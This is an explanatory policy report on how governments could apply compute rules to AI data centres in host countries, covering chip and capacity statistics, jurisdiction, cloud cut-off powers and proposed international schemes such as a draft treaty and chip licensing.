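# Diplomacy on AI compute rules with the countries that host data centres

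## What a compute rule is and why host countries matter

A compute rule is a legal requirement on the computing power behind an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It can cover the chips, the building that houses them, or the size of the job a developer runs on them. Governments have an interest in such rules because the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips working together, and those chips are always located in some country, called the host country. A compute scheme is an agreement among states to apply common rules to large amounts of AI compute. It cannot work inside a data centre unless the host country allows it.

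### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks, the technique behind chatbots and image generators, much faster than an ordinary processor. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics. A data centre is a building that houses many chips, with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI installations hold more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

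Developers use these chips for training and inference. In a training run, the chips process a large amount of data and adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Most compute rules target training because a large training run uses far more computing power at once than inference for a single user.

A training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The speed of a chip or a site is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. A rule can use either measure. A training-compute threshold brings a run or a model under the rule when it exceeds a set total of FLOP, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to the installation itself, whatever it is used for.

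Chips differ in power, so counting them is a poor way to measure computing capacity. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore uses H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. One million would let a developer carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A country with a small share of the world's chips can therefore still host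 very large training runs.

### Why governments can regulate compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute rules. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs, chiefly data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies. A chip is a physical object that officials can count, and they can look up its speed. Only one customer can use it at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off a user by disconnecting the chip from the network or the power. Large sites are also hard to hide because they can cover several football fields and need building permits and grid connections.

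The supply chain is narrow as well. It runs roughly like this:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They can cost $300 million each, and the company expected to ship about 60 of its main model in 2026, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders*.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips and controls nearly all of the packaging step that joins processor and memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.
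- Nvidia, a US company, designs chips that make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google and Amazon design much of the rest.

A government with authority over one of these firms has influence over data centres in countries it does not govern.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the case has limits. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP that a given capability needs, and some narrow models could be dangerous without much compute. Detection also gets harder as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (MW), or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but think the method might fail below that size. Compute rules therefore suit the largest projects, and any fixed threshold will probably cover less of the danger over time.

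### One data centre and three governments

Suppose a US cloud company runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Osaka, and a developer in Brazil rents all of them for 30 days to train a model. This kind of arrangement is ordinary. US cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and several leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute.

An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No installation keeps every chip busy, so we assume 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, the site's 10,000 chips together do 4 × 10^18 operations per second, and a 30-day run (about 2.6 million seconds) uses roughly 10^25 FLOP.

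Japan is the host country. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes that states commonly invoke this principle for data centres. Japanese officials can enter the data centre with a warrant, question the staff and, if the law allows it, have the electricity cut off.

The United States is the home country of the operator, the company that runs the site. It can order that company to hand over records or close the Brazilian account, wherever the chips are. It has used this kind of power before, in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which dealt with US access to data that US companies store abroad, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recounts. The records would be useful because cloud companies commonly bill by the chip-hour. The invoice for this job would show 7.2 million chip-hours, and an official could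 use that figure to work out the largest run the customer could have done.

The United States is also the chip supplier's country, because Nvidia is American, so it can refuse an export licence before the chips leave for Osaka. Once the chips are installed, it has less influence, which comes mostly from its control over the next shipment. The Netherlands and Taiwan have a similar power further up the supply chain, but it is less targeted, since withholding a lithography machine affects future chips in general but not a particular site in Japan.

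So the United States fills two of the three roles here. If the cloud company were Japanese instead of American, the United States would fill only one. Brazil may claim some authority over its own developer or its users' data, but it has no control over the hardware.

The United States would have difficulty running such a rule without Japan. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a unilateral US duty to report foreign customers would raise privacy disputes and could hurt US providers abroad. The United States would also have trouble locating the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Sales records can identify a chip's owner, but finding and inspecting the building requires permits, grid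 data and a right of entry, all of which the host country has.

### The five host duties

A compute scheme may require up to five things of a host country. In practice, the host would meet most of them by passing a law that binds the operators in its territory.

1. Register sites and chips. The operator declares where its large installations are and how much computing power they hold. The United States asked this of companies with large clusters under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. For Osaka, the entry would be one address and 10,000 H100s.
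2. Identify large customers. The operator checks who is renting, as a bank does before it opens an account. The same executive order provided for such checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. In Osaka the operator would have to establish who owns the Brazilian firm and whether it is renting for somebody else.
3. Report or license large training runs. A report tells the government about a run, whereas a licence lets it refuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require approval and monitoring for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Osaka site would pass the lower figure after about 40 minutes.
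4. Admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the simple version: international inspectors visit the site, count the chips and install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed. This needs no new technology, only the host's permission.
5. Enforce a cap or halt. A cap forbids runs above a certain size, and a halt stops work already under way. The same draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the Osaka site would reach before the end of the third day. Somebody must then stop the job, if necessary by cutting the power, and on Japanese soil that means Japan or someone acting with its consent.

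The duties become harder to accept roughly in that order. A register requires some paperwork from an operator, though Sastry and colleagues point out that a record of who has how much compute would be valuable to spies. Foreign inspectors get close to trade secrets and, in some buildings, to military work. A halt requires a government to shut down a lawful business on its own territory because an international body says so. Writers on verification tend to pass over this difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors, but expressly leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis.

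### Why a rule for some hosts may fail

The Brazilian developer does not need to use the chips in Osaka, because it works by remote access, renting computing power over a network. If Japan requires a licence for large runs and another host does not, the developer can place its order there, provided that host has chips to spare. A country that stays outside a scheme and takes in the work the scheme restricts is called a compute haven. The developer could also split the job between the two countries. Scher and Thiergart expect that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together despite being far apart. Each country's register would then show only half of the run, and the hosts would have to compare records to see all of it.

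Companies can also build new data centres elsewhere, though how much a compute rule would affect that choice depends on the duty it imposes. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the economics of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries and found that speed of construction matters most. Even a three-month delay costs a US site about $178 million over its life. A licence that delays construction would therefore be expensive enough for companies to notice. A duty to identify large customers once the site is running would cost far less, and it seems unlikely that many companies would leave a country over it.

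Hosts also start from different positions. In the same model, the usual time from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany, so a government that competes on speed has more to lose from a slow licence. Some hosts already regulate AI by law, while others prefer guidance. Most depend on US chips to varying degrees, and a host with another supplier has less to fear from US pressure.

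The argument that none of this diplomacy is necessary seems right if the chips stay concentrated in few countries, but each large site that a non-US operator opens abroad weakens it. Scher and Thiergart accept that if strict export controls and very good security preserved the US lead, Washington could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. Concentrating the chips would also reduce the number of governments whose participation matters.

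### Denying a rival and making AI safer

Governments regulate AI chips to keep computing power from a rival and to make AI development safer, whoever does it. These purposes are different, but people easily confuse them because the same tools can serve both. For example, a chip register helps to catch smugglers and to find undeclared training runs.

The Osaka case shows how the purposes differ. Under a denial rule, officials want to know who the customer is. Renting to the Brazilian firm breaches the rule if the firm is a front for a company in the rival state, even if the job is small and harmless. If the firm is genuine, officials have no further interest, however dangerous the model is. Under a safety rule, they want to know how large the run is and what precautions the developer has taken, and a developer from California would have to answer the same questions.

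Most of the chip controls in force so far belong to the first kind. ASML says it has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, as eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reports, and no safety promise by a Chinese developer would change that. Some export rules have a third aim, which is commercial and unrelated to what anyone trains on the chips. For example, US licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip requires a showing that sales to China will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

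The two purposes, denial and safety, can overlap. The draft treaty with the 10^24 limit would use export controls, and *The Compute Coalition* argues for keeping most data centres in democracies partly because authoritarian governments are likely to hide AI accidents. A host still needs to know which kind of rule it is being offered. A denial rule doesn't need its target's consent and exempts the country that wrote it. A safety rule has to bind that country's own companies too, or other governments will reasonably see it as a denial rule. It also has to leave hosts that comply better off than those that defy it, and a supplier that has spent years cutting off rivals may struggle to convince hosts that it will.

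## Where AI data-centre capacity is and who controls it

The United States hosts more data-centre capacity than any other country, but its share ranges from 45 per cent to about 75 per cent depending on the measure. The choice of measure matters even more for lower-ranked countries. Germany ranks second by number of data centres but has little AI computing power, while China ranks fourth by number and second in AI computing power. A government working out which host countries a compute scheme needs should look at AI chips, although the data on chips are patchier than the data on buildings.

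### How the ranking changes with the measure

The easiest measure is the number of data centres. *Which country in Europe has the most data centres*, a Euronews article by Yanatma that uses the data-centre directory Cloudscene, lists 5,427 in the United States in 2025, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Japan is tenth with 222, and the European Union (EU) has 2,269 in total. The insurer Allianz Trade puts the American share at 45 per cent of the world's data centres, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. On that basis, the EU has about 19 per cent and China about 4 per cent.

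China probably has more computing capacity than Germany, even if it has fewer data centres. A count of data centres treats a small server hall and a campus with 100,000 AI chips as equal, so countries with many modest sites rank high.

Measuring capacity by electrical power partly solves this problem. The market-research firm Synergy Research Group tracks the megawatts available to computing equipment at hyperscale operators, the large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon and Google. Its *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* puts 54 per cent of that capacity in the United States at the end of 2024, and roughly 15 per cent each in Europe and China. A later release, *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, puts the US share at 55 per cent, up from 52 per cent three years earlier.

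Ireland's standing depends heavily on the measure used. The country has 55 data centres in Yanatma's figures, fewer than Austria or Ukraine, but Dublin is the only European market among the world's 20 largest in Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026).

The 54 per cent is the US share of hyperscale capacity, though writers sometimes quote it as the share of all computing capacity. Hyperscale operators hold 48 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Synergy data reported in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). Other companies' own server rooms make up 32 per cent, and rented space in shared buildings the remaining 20. Capacity is also measured in megawatts, so power for email servers counts the same as power for AI chips.

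The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looks at which chips customers can rent. Its software queries the public interfaces of seven cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, and lists the chips offered in each "availability zone", the smallest location a customer can choose. The OECD then assigns each zone to a tier according to its best chip. The top tier is for chips that can train AI models, the second for chips that can adapt an existing model, and the third for chips that can only run one.

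This is useful for finding out whether a country has any public-cloud chips suitable for training, but, as the OECD acknowledges, it cannot show how many. A zone with a handful of Nvidia A100s, which date from 2020, is in the same tier as one with tens of thousands of the much newer B300. A country with six small zones would therefore rank above a country with one enormous zone. The OECD has not yet added Oracle, CoreWeave and Huawei, and its method misses any cluster that a developer builds for its own use.

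The best measure for a compute scheme is the performance of the AI chips. Epoch AI adds up the operations per second of the large chip clusters it knows of. As of May 2025, it found about three-quarters of the total in the United States and 15 per cent in China, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, put the EU's share below 5 per cent. They also think that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe have less computing power combined than one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

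Epoch's sample includes only clusters with some public record, and coverage is probably uneven. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. If American companies publicise their clusters more than others do, the estimated US share will be too high.

For a newer Epoch estimate, described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, researchers tracked chips through customs records and added data on domestic production. They estimate that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier estimate used a different method and gave a similar result, so the US figure is fairly reliable.

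China's share is less certain because customs records don't accurately count smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China would have about 12 per cent. Anything from 10 to 15 per cent seems reasonable.

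| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of data centres, 2025 (Yanatma; Insurance Business) | 45% | about 4% | about 19% (EU) |
| Hyperscale capacity in megawatts, end of 2024 (Synergy Research Group) | 54% | about 15% | about 15% |
| AI cluster performance, 2025 (Epoch AI; EU figure from Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | about 75% | 15% | under 5% (EU) |
| Destination of AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | no figure |

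### The other hosts

By Epoch's customs-based shares, countries other than the United States and China together host about 18 per cent of AI compute. Applied to the world total for May 2026, that share comes to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. A scheme that covered only the two largest hosts would exclude all of this capacity.

Japan appears to host less data-centre capacity than the size of its economy would suggest. It has a marginal place in Epoch's data, and Tokyo recently dropped out of the 20 largest hyperscale markets (Oladimeji, 2026, *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity*). But Japan's government intends to spend. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed public investment worldwide. Those totals combine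 money already spent with money that has only been announced.

The United Kingdom ranks third by number of buildings, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes it, Germany and Japan as former leaders in scientific supercomputing that now have a marginal role in AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea, Australia or Italy.

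India and Malaysia both have fewer data centres than Japan in Yanatma's ranking. Malaysia's AI capacity is especially hard to judge from trade data because some chips that arrive there seem to go on to other countries. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch says the gap is consistent with smuggling, which would mean that many of those servers are now in China.

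Most of the publicised data-centre capacity in the Gulf does not exist yet. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud does, and CNAS reports that it has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a modest number compared with the largest American installations. The region also faces a risk of military attack that other hosts mostly do not. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain.

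Capacity outside the United States and China is scattered, at least for hyperscale operators. The 20 largest markets listed by Synergy hold 60 per cent of hyperscale capacity. Fifteen are in the United States, four are in the Asia-Pacific region, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and the other is Dublin. At most one of the 20 is therefore outside the United States, China and Ireland. This makes a compute scheme harder to arrange, because it would require negotiations with many governments that each have a small share of capacity.

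### Where new capacity is going

The announced projects would change the picture considerably if companies built them all. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters, which draws heavily on announcements from 2025, includes these:

- a 5,000 MW campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with US partners
- a 3,000 MW site in south-west South Korea, planned for 2028
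- a 1,500 MW site at Neom in Saudi Arabia, whose first 300 MW would open in 2028
- a 1,000 MW campus in France, planned for 2028 with Emirati money
- a 1,000 MW data centre that Reliance Industries plans for 2027 at Jamnagar in western India

Epoch's very rough conversion puts the finished Abu Dhabi campus at 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the whole world had in May 2026. The total is that high partly because the campus's chips would do more work per megawatt. If the campus opens as planned, any compute scheme would need to include the UAE.

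Announcements are weak evidence, though. Epoch derived several of these capacity figures from a stated number of megawatts and guessed some of the opening dates. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, the dataset of 775 projects outside the United States, records serious delays, cancellations or similar trouble for 12 per cent of projects overall, including 30 per cent in Malaysia, 25 per cent in France, 18 per cent in Japan and 10 per cent in India. A low figure does not necessarily mean that projects run smoothly, since the researchers could only record reported trouble.

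Electricity may be another limit. At full power, the Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5 per cent of what the Gulf states together generated in 2023, according to Carnegie's figures.

The United States is building quickly. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 large data centres in the worldwide pipeline, almost half of them in the United States, and forecasts that total US capacity will double in three years. The US share could therefore decline gradually as other countries build, but a rapid fall seems unlikely.

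Such comparisons largely omit China's plans, which the Federal Reserve left out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Chips probably limit China's capacity more than sites do, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

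#### How long a new site takes

The ten-country model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of how fast hosts can build data centres. It covers Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not cover Japan, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, so there are no comparable build times for them.

The time from a project's announcement or groundbreaking to its first running chips ranges from 22 months in the UAE to 42 in Germany. It is 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea, and between two and three years in most of the other countries. Each figure averages two cases, one where the operator generates its own electricity at first, usually from gas, and one where it waits for the grid. In the United States, the first takes 18 months and the second takes 30.

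These estimates are less certain than they look. The American ones are based on 20 sites in Epoch's data, where on-site power took an average of 13 months and grid power 25. The researchers added about five months to each average because queues have lengthened and Epoch's data may favour unusually fast projects. The estimate for India's grid is based on only two data centres, in Mumbai and Chennai. The researchers report moderate-to-high confidence for the United States and moderate-to-low confidence everywhere else. The two-month difference between the UAE and the United States is therefore close to meaningless, but the 18-month difference between the United States and Germany is probably real.

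The ranking also changes easily. In the baseline, which excludes the war with Iran, the UAE site is worth 3.5 per cent more over its life than the American one. A short war that delays Emirati construction by six months would put the UAE 1.7 per cent behind the United States, and a long war would drop it to sixth place. If American projects ran a year late, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

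Build times also cast doubt on some of the announcements. A 100 MW site in South Korea typically takes 40 months to run its first chips, so 3,000 MW by 2028 looks very optimistic. Colt, a data-centre company, took six years after buying the land to open 100 MW in Mumbai, so the 2027 date for Jamnagar looks doubtful too.

Slow construction helps a compute scheme because it gives the other members time to respond if a country tries to become a compute haven. A large new site usually takes two years or more to bring into operation, and satellite images could show it being built. The other members would have much less time if the haven already had chips and rented them to different customers.

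### Which governments have legal authority

A data centre's location determines which government can send officials to the building, but it does not settle who can give orders to the company inside. Lawyers distinguish two grounds for such authority, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* takes its account of them from a standard American restatement of foreign relations law.

The territorial principle lets Japan regulate the cloud company in the Osaka example. It also lets a state regulate conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within its territory. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own nationals wherever they are. Companies count as nationals, so the United States can also regulate the cloud company, which is American.

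Both claims can be valid at once. Whether a claim gives a government control in practice depends on whether the government can punish disobedience, whether the company cooperates and what treaties exist. The US government, for instance, can fine a US company at home for ignoring an order about a data centre in Osaka.

An operator's home government could enforce customer checks and reporting of large training runs from a distance. Inspections need the host country's cooperation, as does any register meant to include operators from several countries. If a host refused both, the United States would have only US companies' own records and no independent way to check them on site.

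Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that a country can more easily tax, inspect and bargain with a foreign company that has sunk capital there than one that serves its market from abroad. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya still depends on foreign chips and software updates, but Microsoft cannot move the building out of the country.

### Cutting off a service and compelling data

An operator's home government can make the operator stop serving a foreign customer or hand over that customer's data. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, calls the first power the kill switch and the second the long arm, and argues that European politicians tend to conflate them.

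The legal power to cut off a service comes mostly from sanctions and export controls. The US Treasury can bar American companies from doing business with a named person or organisation, and the Commerce Department can bar the supply of US technology by destination, use or type of user. The operator then has to comply, regardless of its contract with the customer.

The best-known case concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It corrected this testimony as inaccurate after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service altogether.

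It is still somewhat unclear who cut off the email, but the case matters for host countries either way. A sanction on one man put the whole court's email at risk, and the United States did not need the consent of the Netherlands, where the court sits. A host country has little protection if an American company runs the accounts, even when the customer or the servers are on its territory.

A cut-off can also be much broader than its purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, after someone reportedly found a way around the safeguards of one of them. No host country had done anything to provoke the order. Chavez recounts that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everybody, and that the government later reversed the order.

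The US government can compel providers to disclose customers' data without interrupting the service, and a secrecy order may prevent the customer from ever finding out. Under the CLOUD Act, investigators in a criminal case can order a US provider to produce data it holds and controls, even if the data are stored abroad. The United Kingdom and Australia have agreements with the United States that set reciprocal rules for such requests. US intelligence agencies have separate powers, chiefly under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them secretly require providers to help monitor foreigners abroad.

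Providers resist orders for data by contesting them in court and by offering encryption for which only the customer has the key, so the provider can hand over only scrambled files. Such encryption protects stored data well but data in active use less well. It generally does not hide metadata, the records about a service rather than its content.

That limit on encryption suits compute rules, because an official can estimate the size of a training run from the operator's billing records without reading the model or its training data. But the CLOUD Act would not be enough for a compute scheme, because it serves investigators who already have a case. A duty to report every large run would need a separate law.

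Host countries resent the United States' power to cut off cloud services and to order companies to disclose data. In response, the EU's proposed sovereignty legislation would favour cloud services beyond the reach of foreign governments. Chavez notes that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and updates, which would leave the United States some ability to cut it off. European ownership protects better against disclosure orders, provided that no US company can access the data.

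### Who operates the data centres abroad

The more foreign data centres US companies run, the further US authority extends through them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* is the main attempt to count these data centres. In 2024 its researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, starting each time with the same question to an AI search tool, and checked everything they recorded by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They defined an operator as a company that runs the site or provides the cloud service on it, which excludes companies that only sold chips or lent money.

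US companies operate 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value. Their share of value rises to 56 per cent for projects with a reported AI use.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (hosts other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
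| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American operators are common across the Americas and Europe and in parts of the Middle East. In 26 countries, they account for all the investment that the researchers could link to a US or Chinese operator. Chinese operators account for all of it in eight countries, mainly in Africa and South Asia. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia have both American and Chinese operators. For most host countries, then, either the United States is the only operator's home government that might help enforce a compute rule, or there is no such government.

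The researchers also say that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the value outside the United States. That figure appears to include Chinese companies operating in China. Chinese operators have only 1 per cent of the value outside China, so the foreign share is closer to 49 per cent.

The data also have larger limitations. They stop in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the giant projects in the Gulf. Investment is a rough measure of computing capacity, since a dollar buys different amounts of it in different places. The search question was about "sovereign compute projects", which may have turned up government schemes more readily than ordinary commercial sites. No operator was identified for 36 per cent of the value, so the American share could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of those sites has a US operator, to 84 per cent, if they all do.

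From these figures the researchers estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity, through either territory or companies. They take Synergy's 54 per cent for capacity on US soil and add 48 per cent of the remainder. Synergy's figure covers only hyperscale operators and includes much capacity that has nothing to do with AI, so Epoch's customs-based shares are a better starting point. With 72 per cent in the United States, and US operators running 56 per cent of the 18 per cent that lies outside both the United States and China, the total is about 82 per cent. This calculation mixes data from different years, but about four-fifths is plausible for AI.

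Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most leading AI developers rent their chips, but it may be more useful for compute rules to bind the owners, because each owner deals with all of its tenants.

Government projects do not always change this. An Emirati government department owns Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" cloud, but Oracle, an American company, operates it. SK Telecom, by contrast, bought its own Nvidia chips, eventually about 1,500, to train a large Korean-language model in South Korea. The CNAS index suggests that the Emirati arrangement is more typical. More than three-fifths of the projects it tracks have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. But the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from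 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, so the balance may be shifting.

Washington has the least reach through its companies in places where the 2024 search found large investments but no US or Chinese operator for them. The researchers name India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, where they found more than $10 billion of such projects. Some of these sites may well have an unannounced American operator. Where they do not, the United States has no company running the site that it can give orders to, and would have to rely on the host's agreement or on its control of the chips, which extends to many foreign-made ones under the foreign direct product rule. That control is still wide, because every AI project in the dataset with information about its chips used American designs.

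## What proposed international schemes would require of host countries

Three published proposals show how much a compute scheme might require of a host country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national rules, adding international inspections over years or decades, and eventually withholding advanced chips from countries that refuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP limit, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls, some inside the chips, that would let governments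 stop large training runs.

The month-long run in Osaka, at about 10^25 FLOP, is well below the 10^26 FLOP that Belfield treats as the usual starting point for extra scrutiny. It is at the Pause Button's ceiling and ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

| | Belfield | MIRI draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register sites and chips | Every top-end chip | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Every high-performance chip, with its owner, location and declared use |
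| Identify large customers | Operators report large foreign jobs | No separate duty | Identity checks above a set amount of compute |
| Report or license runs | Reports first, approval later | Approval above 10^22 FLOP | Chips need a renewable licence |
| Admit inspectors | Late, and only at the largest sites | From the start, with continuing access | Routine audits and surprise visits |
| Enforce a cap or halt | No fixed cap, but regulators can refuse a run | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^25 FLOP |
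| Who must join | US, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | US and China first, then as many others as possible | Not specified |
| Outsiders | Cannot import top-end chips in quantity | No AI chips, and possibly sanctions or worse | Limits on chip imports |

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, though there is some public demand for one. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. But signing a statement is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors, so the signatures are weak evidence of what host governments would agree to.

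### What a host would have to do

Belfield's scheme would be the easiest for a host country to start. The host's government would first require developers to announce large training runs, and later to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Operators of the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. An International AI Agency would then write common standards and check that countries follow them. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants and also promotes nuclear energy, so it would also help its members benefit from AI.

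Inspections would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. A slow start is politically realistic, but the first step has become harder since he wrote in September 2024. The United States has since revoked Executive Order 14110 and would have to bring back a reporting rule before asking other countries for one.

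The MIRI draft would require a host country to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and bring it into a declared site within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips, but some small clusters might have to move to a larger data centre and be used remotely. The host would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

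For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the host would also have to provide the training code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian developer would therefore need more than Japan's consent to do even a small run in Osaka. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, though companies have already completed runs of that size. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

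The Pause Button relies more on the chips themselves. One of its mechanisms, offline licensing, works without an internet connection and gives each chip a fixed budget of FLOP. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence from a central authority, which could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country. Al Ramiah and colleagues report an estimate that a version using only a software update could be ready within a year, but a well-funded attacker might get round it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years.

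Licensed chips would make enforcement less dependent on the host. Under the other two schemes, Japanese officials may have to enter a building in Osaka to stop a run. With licensed chips, the authority could stop it by not renewing the licence, whether or not Japan agreed. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body, a choice that would matter greatly to the host.

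### Who has to join

Belfield begins his case for withholding chips with compute havens, which he compares to tax havens. A haven would expose countries that had regulated their own companies to unfair competition and to danger from whatever its customers built. He doubts that those countries would keep selling chips to a haven.

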